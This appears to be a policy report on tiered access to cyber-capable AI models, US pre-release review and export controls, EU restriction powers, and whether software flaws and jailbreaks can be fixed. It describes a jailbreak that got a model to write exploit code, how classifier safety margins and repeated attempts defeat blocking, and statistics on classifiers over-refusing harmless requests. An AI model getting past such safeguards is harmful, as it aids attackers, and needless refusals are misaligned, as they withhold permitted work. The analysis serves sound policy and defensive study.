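1. A person or organisation applies. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company may ask about the applicant's security experience, the defensive work they plan and the account they will use.
2. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity and weighs the risk and the intended use. Approval is not automatic.
3. For approved users, the classifiers block fewer requests. The users can analyse malicious software, look for flaws and test whether a patch works.
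4. Some requests stay blocked, including those for stealing passwords, spreading malware or attacking other people's systems.
5. Users whose authorised work still runs into refusals may get GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model, in exchange for stronger verification and closer controls on their accounts.

OpenAI illustrated the levels with a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a program that exploited the flaw and offered safer help, such as a way to check whether a system was affected. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but would not run it against a live computer. GPT-5.5-Cyber also ran the exploit against a live computer. OpenAI said it had trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable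 than GPT-5.5.

In August OpenAI reorganised access within Daybreak, its wider security programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that Daybreak Blue covers defensive work with general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced work, including some offensive tasks. OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of them, ordinary Sol to 1.5% and the Blue version to 2%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Defenders who do this kind of work therefore need Red, because joining Blue makes almost no difference.

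### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's public and restricted products use the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers check for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. If a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no switch to Opus 4.8. Users of Mythos 5 get the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

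Anthropic can remove the safeguards separately. For example, it planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. It also requires traffic on these models to be stored for 30 days by default so it can look for new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

The public therefore gets almost all of the model's general ability, while a small set of subjects stays restricted. This approach is less precise at the edges of those subjects. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8 because it preferred to release the model quickly with overly broad safeguards rather than later with precise ones.

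Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 still used this design in November 2026. Both start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reported 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributed the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, but flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Teams can apply for adjusted safeguards if the existing ones interfere with their legitimate work.

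### A tiered system for all AI

OpenAI and Anthropic set the tiers in their own programmes. In September, Toh and Jain (2026) proposed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, should set the tiers for AI in general. They argue that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more able to cause harm.

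MAIAM has three tiers. Systems for learning are weak enough for anyone to use anonymously or download. Systems for exploration serve researchers and businesses, with registration and monitoring that become stricter as the systems become more capable. Only vetted organisations with a legitimate need can use frontier systems, and the operator records their access and can withdraw it.

An assessor would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The system would then go in the highest tier that any of these ratings indicated. A homework tutor that could also act for long periods with authority over outside accounts would move towards the frontier tier, whatever its label. A system that had not yet been shown to be safe could go up a tier provisionally until its developer supplied the evidence. That provision works like an exit condition,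 although the proposal's abstract principle does not quantify how much evidence is enough.

Read strictly, MAIAM would restrict access more than the companies currently do. Fable 5 was a frontier model that any paying customer could use because classifiers covered its most dangerous abilities. Toh and Jain would reserve frontier systems for vetted users and give the general public deliberately weaker ones. Both approaches vary access between people, but they differ on whether safeguards can make the strongest model fit for everyone.

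### Who gets left out

The main objection to lasting tiers is that whoever runs them chooses who may defend themselves. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers" because access to their models had become a competitive advantage, alongside talent and data. Both companies were also considering stock-market listings, and selective access let them sell their most powerful products while keeping control of them. McConnell complained that the approach excluded most people in cybersecurity.

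The rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, show who finds it easiest to get in.

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Default user limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but slower because of high demand |
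| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent researcher can get the lowest tier with a paid plan, a government identity document and possibly a live photograph. Red Team Access is harder for a small company to get. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A new firm cannot meet the registration requirement, however skilled its staff are.

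Foreign defenders face another difficulty because Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. A company that tests power grids in Brazil, for example, would need a foreign government's involvement to get the model's full help. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, but the published rules describe no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

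Defenders of tiers reply that a small hospital does not need the model itself if its security supplier has it. In June, OpenAI began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products and services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic described similar work to build Mythos into existing security tools in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Access through suppliers can protect far more people than direct access would, and it keeps the model with firms the developer has checked.

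This is a partial answer. A customer protected this way depends on both the supplier and the developer, and has to pay at least one of them. As of October, Anthropic accepted applications for services in which the supplier's staff use the model and for defensive products whose customers cannot direct it, but it did not yet allow products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Independent researchers also do work that suppliers may not want to pay for, such as checking little-used open-source software. Letting an independent body make the choice, as MAIAM would, could reduce the commercial conflict of interest, but that body would still have to refuse someone.

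### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whom to trust with the decision. Supporters of a fixed end date worry that a reviewer without one would never have to finish, while those who favour mandatory standards don't want a developer judging its own product when competitors are about to release theirs. Tiered access also depends on trust, because someone has to approve each user for as long as the programme runs.

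The views also rest on different beliefs about whether anyone can fix the problem. A fixed end date makes most sense if reviewers can find the important faults quickly and developers can repair them. A condition suits faults that developers can repair, but not on a predictable schedule. If defenders and attackers need the same help, better safeguards may never fully separate them, and the case for lasting tiers is much stronger. Anthropic's joint launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had elements of both.

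Anthropic's forecast that others would catch up in 6 to 12 months was a reason to give defenders a head start, but also a reason not to wait long, since a hold on one company's model does little once attackers can get an equivalent elsewhere. Tiered access has the same weakness, because vetting users keeps an ability scarce only while no other developer offers it without vetting.

Finally, people disagree about whether temporary controls end. OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to widen access, and the government did lift its June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the restrictions on the strongest hacking abilities carried over from one Mythos model to the next. If controls on dangerous technology usually end when the danger passes, a hold without an end date is a modest risk. If they usually last until someone forces them to end, then access tiers and holds with a condition for ending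 them need deadlines too.

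## Who decides in the United States, and whether the decision can be challenged

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary government review of the most capable AI models before release. The review can delay a model only for a limited time, and companies do not have to take part. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on one company without making a general rule. This was the first time the government had used such a letter to delay an AI model. The letter bound Anthropic immediately and had no time limit.

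### What the executive order provides

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to prepare the review. The main ones were the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence.

They had to build a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests of a model's cybersecurity capabilities, and choose a threshold. A model above the threshold is a *covered frontier model*. The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Tillipman (2026) pointed out in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that nothing in the order makes this decision depend on a developer's request. The government could therefore designate a model whose developer never volunteered it.

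The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the industry. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days in the second item come before release to trusted partners, though press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public gets it. The government could have a model for 30 days, and selected companies could then have it for six months, without violating the order. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 was part of this second stage.

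The order also does not require the agencies to approve or reject a model, and it does not say what happens if 30 days pass without a decision. The most natural reading is that the developer may then go ahead, because taking part is voluntary and the developer chooses the release date. But the order does not specify when the 30 days start or whether officials may ask for more time.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This is narrower than a ban, because officials keep any power that Congress has given them in other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Commerce relied on such a law when it wrote to Anthropic. Critics such as the R Street Institute had good reason to say that the letter went against the order's purpose, but it probably did not breach the order's wording.

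Section 5 also contains a standard clause stating that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that disagrees with its designation or with the choice of partners has no remedy under the order.

### From 90 days to 30

The final limit was 30 days, compared with 90 in the draft and the 14 that some in the industry had wanted. The White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in the Oval Office in May, then cancelled it hours beforehand. According to Tillipman, the cancellation followed phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. Opponents of the draft worried about competition with China and also feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

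Trump signed the revised order twelve days later, with the shorter period and the clause on licensing. The order gives no technical reason for 30 days, such as how long the tests take. The number looks negotiated, so it is weak evidence of how long a proper review takes.

The order also moved the main decision to a more secretive part of the government. Since 2024 the Commerce Department's testing body, now called CAISI, had evaluated models under publicly announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its assessments while agencies carried out the order.

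Tillipman considers this the wrong design. She thinks CAISI should run a public standard and the NSA should contribute what it knows about threats in a confidential annex. She accepts that CAISI lacks the money and legal backing to do this today.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

White House staff presented the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August. The administration did not plan to publish it, and the order did not require it to, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

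The sources told Axios that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. "Closed-source" here means that the developer does not let outsiders download the model. They said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. A developer therefore has to guess whether its model meets those two criteria.

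The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Mitchell (2026) reported for the Daily Signal that officials told the industry they might add open models later. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Some open-model companies still dislike the exclusion because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

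During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and employees' access would be limited. Nolan took this to mean that a developer's own staff might lose some use of their model during the review. Officials from several agencies would share the review, so no single office would be responsible for finishing it. The officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the tests more realistic but also makes the 30 days more likely to follow the developer's own testing than to overlap with it.

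In September, Axios reported that companies in the process were relying partly on memory of the final document, because officials had not let them scan or photograph it at the August meeting. They had seen and commented on a draft. Sources still did not know how to start a review, who would carry it out or how to tell whether a model was covered. One described the definition of a covered model as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". A White House official said work with the industry to implement the framework was continuing.

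### How an "is informed" letter works

Export controls usually apply through published rules, which exporters check to see whether their product, customer or destination needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can also send an individual company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for particular transactions.

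BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of computer chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. It does not publish them, but broader public rules often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter of 12 June was far broader, applying to every foreign national in the world.

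Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reported that the requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it in another letter. Disobeying the requirement could bring criminal and civil penalties.

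Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) set out.

The first power, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the president to run a process in which several agencies identify these technologies. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology and how controls would affect its development in the United States, and they must give the public notice and a chance to comment. The Commerce Department then controls the technologies identified, and may use "interim controls", such as telling one person that they need a licence. An export control expert told Dawn that the department had never used this power.

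The section sets no maximum length for an interim measure, though the word "interim" suggests a short one. It requires Commerce to report to Congress on its actions at least every 180 days, so a hold as short as the one on Fable 5 could begin and end between two reports.

The second ground is a regulation on military intelligence, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in China, Russia or certain other countries will get the product. The company can apply for a licence, but BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so applying was unlikely to help Anthropic.

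Lawyers doubted that either legal ground extended that far. Customers use Anthropic's models over the internet and never receive a copy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown noted that these opinions were still on the BIS website and that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The firm thought the models' reported abilities provided a factual basis for concern about foreign military use, but it knew of no precedent for requiring licences worldwide because of that concern.

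The process is also in dispute. In July, BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Critics can reasonably argue that it did need one, because the statute ties Commerce's controls to technology that the interagency process has identified. Kessler's side could answer that an interim control would be of little use in an emergency if it had to wait for a public comment period.

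### Reasons, appeals and the courts

Lutnick's letter named a type of risk but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Six days into the hold, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him for the evidence. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what criteria and timeline Commerce would use to restore access, and who in the administration could make that decision. Commerce could have answered these questions in a notice of restriction on the first day.

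When Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported. Other developers could not tell from that phrase which safeguards would satisfy the department.

Export rules do provide an appeal. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, as it stood in August 2026, it works as follows:

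1. A person whom a BIS action directly harms can appeal to the BIS Under Secretary within 45 days.
2. The appellant can ask for an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary may refuse.
3. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it.
4. The Under Secretary decides within "a reasonable time" and gives written reasons.
5. The decision is final.

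"Is informed" letters are not on the list of actions excluded from this appeal procedure, so Anthropic could probably have used it. But the appeal would have gone to Kessler. His superior, Lutnick, had signed the letter, and Kessler later defended it before Congress. Kessler could have passed the case to another BIS official, but not to anyone independent of the department. Anthropic negotiated instead, and the controls ended well before the 45 days ran out.

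Export-control decisions are harder to challenge in court than most agency decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires US agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets people sue over arbitrary decisions, but section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control functions from those parts of the Act. ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded that a similar exemption in an earlier export law made licensing decisions final and unreviewable.

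Some kinds of lawsuit may still be possible. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded the authority Congress gave it. If such a case went ahead, BIS rules would let the government show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the other side.

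Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported that Legion dropped its case after Commerce lifted the controls. The court therefore did not rule on the main legal question, whether BIS can control access to a model that never leaves the developer's servers. A government that lifts each restriction within a few weeks could avoid a ruling for a long time, even unintentionally.

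Customers are in a weaker position than developers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observed in *Sovereign by necessity?* that customers can lose a model without notice, and that they usually have no claim under their contract because the supplier is obeying the law.

### The European Union's power to restrict a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to restrict a general-purpose AI model's access to the EU market. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider then offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

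Article 94 applies the procedural rights from the EU's general rules on product safety. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. The provider can also go to the EU's courts.

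| | Review under Executive Order 14409 | "Is informed" letter | Restriction under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What finding justifies it? | A score on a classified benchmark | A risk to national security; Anthropic's letter gave no evidence | Exact grounds, which the Commission must state |
| What would end it? | Nothing stated | A later letter from BIS | A Commission decision, for example after the provider fixes the problem |
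| Is there a date? | Up to 30 days for the government, then no limit for trusted partners | No | No |
| What if nobody decides? | Probably release, because the review is voluntary | Continued hold | Continued hold |
| Who decides, and who can object? | NSA director for the designation, several agencies for the review; no enforceable rights | Commerce Department; appeal within BIS and limited access to courts | European Commission; right to be heard and access to courts |

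Under the EU procedure, a provider would know what it had to answer, though the hold would not necessarily be shorter, since the procedure has no end date either. Its provision for urgent cases is also relevant to the US dispute, because it lets the Commission act quickly but still requires it to give the provider an explanation and a hearing.

### The case for secrecy and discretion

The Trump administration has not argued its case at length. The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its decision not to publish the framework and, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, did not answer a request for its reasons. Mitchell reported two defences, national security and the fact that the document was still changing.

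The security argument for keeping the tests themselves secret is strong. Hostile governments could learn from a published benchmark which attacks US officials fear most, and developers could train their models to do well on it without making them safer. Tillipman, a critic of the framework, expects that anyone who saw the prompts and scoring rules would game them almost immediately. Developers could similarly aim just below a public threshold.

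Officials also need to be able to act quickly, because a way around a model's safeguards can spread online long before a public consultation ends. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, strongly opposes the administration's approach, but its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

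A Semafor columnist offered a milder explanation for the secrecy, suggesting that the government had not yet worked out much to hide. The September reports that basic questions remained unanswered fit this view. If it is right, publication would reveal an unfinished process and do little harm to security.

### What the critics want published

Most critics accept secret tests but object to a secret procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the framework.

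Representative Lori Trahan objects to the secrecy of the review and to who runs it. AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", she told Nolan. Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of the most capable models under civilian leadership.

Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the secrecy defeats the purpose of the review. An outside evaluation is useful because the public can use it to check a developer's safety claims. If people don't know the criteria or the result, they cannot tell whether merit or political connections determined if a model passed or failed. Londoño would withhold details that could help an attacker and publish the rest, including the definition of a covered model.

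This argument is strongest if the review is meant to reassure the public. The order, however, is mostly about giving the government and operators of critical infrastructure time to strengthen their defences. A secret review could give them that time, but it could not show outsiders that a hold was justified, or that it had ended because someone had fixed the problem.

The most detailed alternative comes from De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. She accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, and asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it. For each one she proposes a remedy:

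- *What makes a model covered?* The government should publish the types of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, so that developers can predict whether a model will qualify.
- *How long can the review last?* There should be a maximum period, followed by release unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.
- *Who gets early access?* The government should publish its criteria. About 100 organisations had access when she wrote, but nobody outside knew how officials had chosen them.
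- *What can a developer do about a wrong decision?* It should get written reasons, a stated way out of the restriction and an appeal to a different authority.
- *What will the public learn?* The government should publish yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and promptly announce any restriction.

De Mooy notes that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret methods of assessment. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because anyone can measure the length of a key, whereas a model's skill at hacking depends on how testers prompt it and which tools they give it. She suggests screening models first by a public measure of computing power or ability, then using secret tests. Developers would then know when to expect a review, even if they could not predict its result.

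### How voluntary the review is

No law requires a developer to submit a model under the order, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. Tillipman nevertheless expects the review to become compulsory in practice for companies that sell to the government. She describes three ways this could happen:

1. Congress could make participation a condition of selling AI to federal agencies.
2. The White House could order agencies to prefer or require reviewed models, and officials could write this into the purchasing rules.
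3. An agency could simply give a bidder a better score for taking part, without any new law or general rule.

The third would be the hardest to notice or challenge. It could also reach companies that never deal with the government directly, because a contractor that uses another company's model may pass its obligations on to that company. Tillipman cites FedRAMP, the US programme for checking the security of cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, soon became a practical requirement for selling to them, and later entered federal law.

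Tillipman wrote in June, before the framework was finished, and was predicting what agencies would do. But developers already had a reason to avoid offending the government. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk over a contract dispute. A court had temporarily blocked the label when Tillipman wrote. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal appeals court upheld a Pentagon designation in September, and that designation still stood in mid-November.

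The Center for American Progress sees the June letter to Anthropic as a threat to every other developer. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, a change Altman publicly called "bad news". OpenAI had just seen Commerce take Anthropic's models offline in one evening, but nobody outside the company can know whether it would have agreed without that example.

Semafor reported that some firms that did not attend the August briefing might not volunteer for the review because they knew too little about it. The review could therefore be nearly compulsory for the largest developers but inaccessible to smaller ones.

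The letter can also weaken the 30-day limit. If officials still have concerns on day 30, the developer may proceed under the order, but Commerce could send an "is informed" letter the same day and start a hold with no end date. A developer that knows this may prefer to wait, and to outsiders the delay would look like the company's own choice.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace this arrangement with an explicit, temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each restriction, which courts could review and Congress might be able to overturn. The same safeguards would apply to restrictions under any other law, so officials could not avoid them by using export controls.

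## Whether the problem under review can be fixed

A review can end on its own only if someone can finish its task. Developers regularly block individual jailbreaks, and maintainers regularly fix individual software flaws, but the list of known flaws awaiting repair still grew in 2026.

### Patching other people's software

Maintainers can permanently fix a single flaw. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. wolfSSL had a patch before Anthropic published its full technical analysis of the flaw.

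The number of flaws makes them difficult to fix. Anthropic reported that by 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. A hold that lasts "until the serious flaws are fixed" would therefore need someone to decide which flaws are serious.

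Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard that counts flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces its totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
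| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The comparison is rough. The November totals include findings from other Claude models, and Anthropic had just removed many duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Even so, the share of reports with a patch doubled, while the number without one almost tripled. Maintainers received about 150 new reports a week and released about 23 patches.

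In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before the details become public. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so the count doesn't include those patches. And many maintainers were overloaded.

By November the 90-day period explained much less, because more than five months had passed since 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by that date, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no patch on the dashboard. Some of the unpatched reports may be mistaken, however, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check.

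Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that already have patches, so it cannot show how long the rest will take.

Repairs go faster when someone pays for them. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In open source, it helps to send a repair along with the report. Trail of Bits, a security company that does this, lists 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. It has written patches for 679, and maintainers have accepted 472, which is 70% of the patches and 23% of all the reported issues. Writing the repair seems to be a larger obstacle than getting a maintainer to accept it.

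A patch protects people only once they install it. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, even if few users have installed it. The industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, so that users have time to update. But attackers can sometimes work out the flaw without those details by studying the patch.

### A worked example with invented rates

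Suppose a hold begins with *B* known flaws, researchers find *d* more each week, and maintainers patch *p* each week. The list of known, unpatched flaws will be empty after *B* ÷ (*p* − *d*) weeks if *p* is larger than *d*, and will never empty otherwise.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| What must happen before release | Known flaws at the start | Found per week | Patched per week | Time needed |
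|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers patch every known flaw | 2,000 | 300 | 100 | Never; 12,400 remain after a year |
| Maintainers patch every known flaw in the 50 most widely used systems | 400 | 15 | 40 | 16 weeks |
| Maintainers patch the flaws in those 50 systems that were on a list on day one | 400 | None added | 40 | 10 weeks |

Narrowing the task to the most important systems shortens an endless hold to 16 weeks. But that hold would also become endless if a stronger model raised discovery in those systems from 15 flaws a week to 45. The fixed list would still take 10 weeks, but it would leave out a dangerous flaw that someone finds on day two. If the hold also had to last another six weeks for most users to install the patches, the fixed list would take 16 weeks in total.

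Real rates change over time. Anthropic expects models of this class eventually to help programmers catch mistakes before they release their software, which would reduce the number of new flaws. A given model may also run out of flaws it can find in old code, though a better model can then find more. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This gives reason to doubt that any search will be the last, but it also shows that a well-staffed organisation can fix a long list of flaws in one product.

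If Anthropic's hold on Mythos-class models had depended on patching every reported flaw, its end would have been further away in November than in May, according to the dashboard's figures.

### How Fable 5's classifiers work

The model's own safeguards are easier to repair because the developer controls them. In July, after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic described four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers try to tell apart:

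- *Prohibited use* helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power system. The classifiers should block all of it.
- *High-risk dual use* includes writing exploits and testing a company's defences by breaking in. Professionals do this work legitimately, but Anthropic blocks it in Fable 5 until it has better ways to confirm who is asking.
- *Low-risk dual use* mostly helps defenders, for example by finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but still blocks a large share.
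- *Benign use* includes debugging, installing patches and studying records of past attacks. The classifiers should allow it, but sometimes block it by mistake.

A classifier cannot sort every request correctly, so Anthropic sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless. This *safety margin* makes a slightly ambiguous dangerous request less likely to get through. It also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that Anthropic blocked as a precaution.

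Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin makes the model less useful. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reported that Fable 5 scored 93% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but 56% when refusals counted as failures. The biology and chemistry filters probably account for most of that drop, so it does not show how much the cybersecurity classifiers reduce the model's usefulness. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* used the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were at launch.

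### What Anthropic repaired in June 2026

Amazon researchers reported a technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin, partly because weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour.

This produced the block rate of over 99%, but it also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often. Anthropic said that in the few remaining cases, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers from CAISI tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

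Anthropic was able to finish this repair because it had a specific technique to block and could test whether it had succeeded. The work took about two weeks.

The 99% figure is weak evidence about the next technique, though. Blocking 99% of attempts would also not be enough by itself to stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring matters because repeated attempts leave a pattern that Anthropic can look for.

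A developer can also pass a test of one technique by blocking more requests of every kind. Anyone judging a repair therefore needs to know how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks, and Anthropic did not publish that number with its announcement.

A developer can narrow the margin again after release. Anthropic did so for biology in August, and its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reported that the updated classifier blocked many fewer harmless requests than the one used at launch. A hold can therefore end before the safeguards are precise, provided users can tolerate some unnecessary refusals for a while.

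### Why nobody can promise a model without jailbreaks

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank paper, explains why no model fully resists jailbreaks. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. More and better examples improve its accuracy, but no model judges every new request correctly, and an attacker can search for the ones it gets wrong.

Test results also go out of date quickly, because a model that passes every current test may fail one invented next month. By January 2026, Anthropic's defences had survived more than 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These were different companies' safeguards, so the results do not show that Anthropic's had become weaker. But CNAS describes a much stronger method of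 attack that the institute developed in February, after Anthropic's result.

Developers can still make jailbreaks rarer, less useful and harder to find, so a workable condition for ending the review needs a threshold for how serious a jailbreak must be to keep a model from release.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates each jailbreak as none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

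The assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

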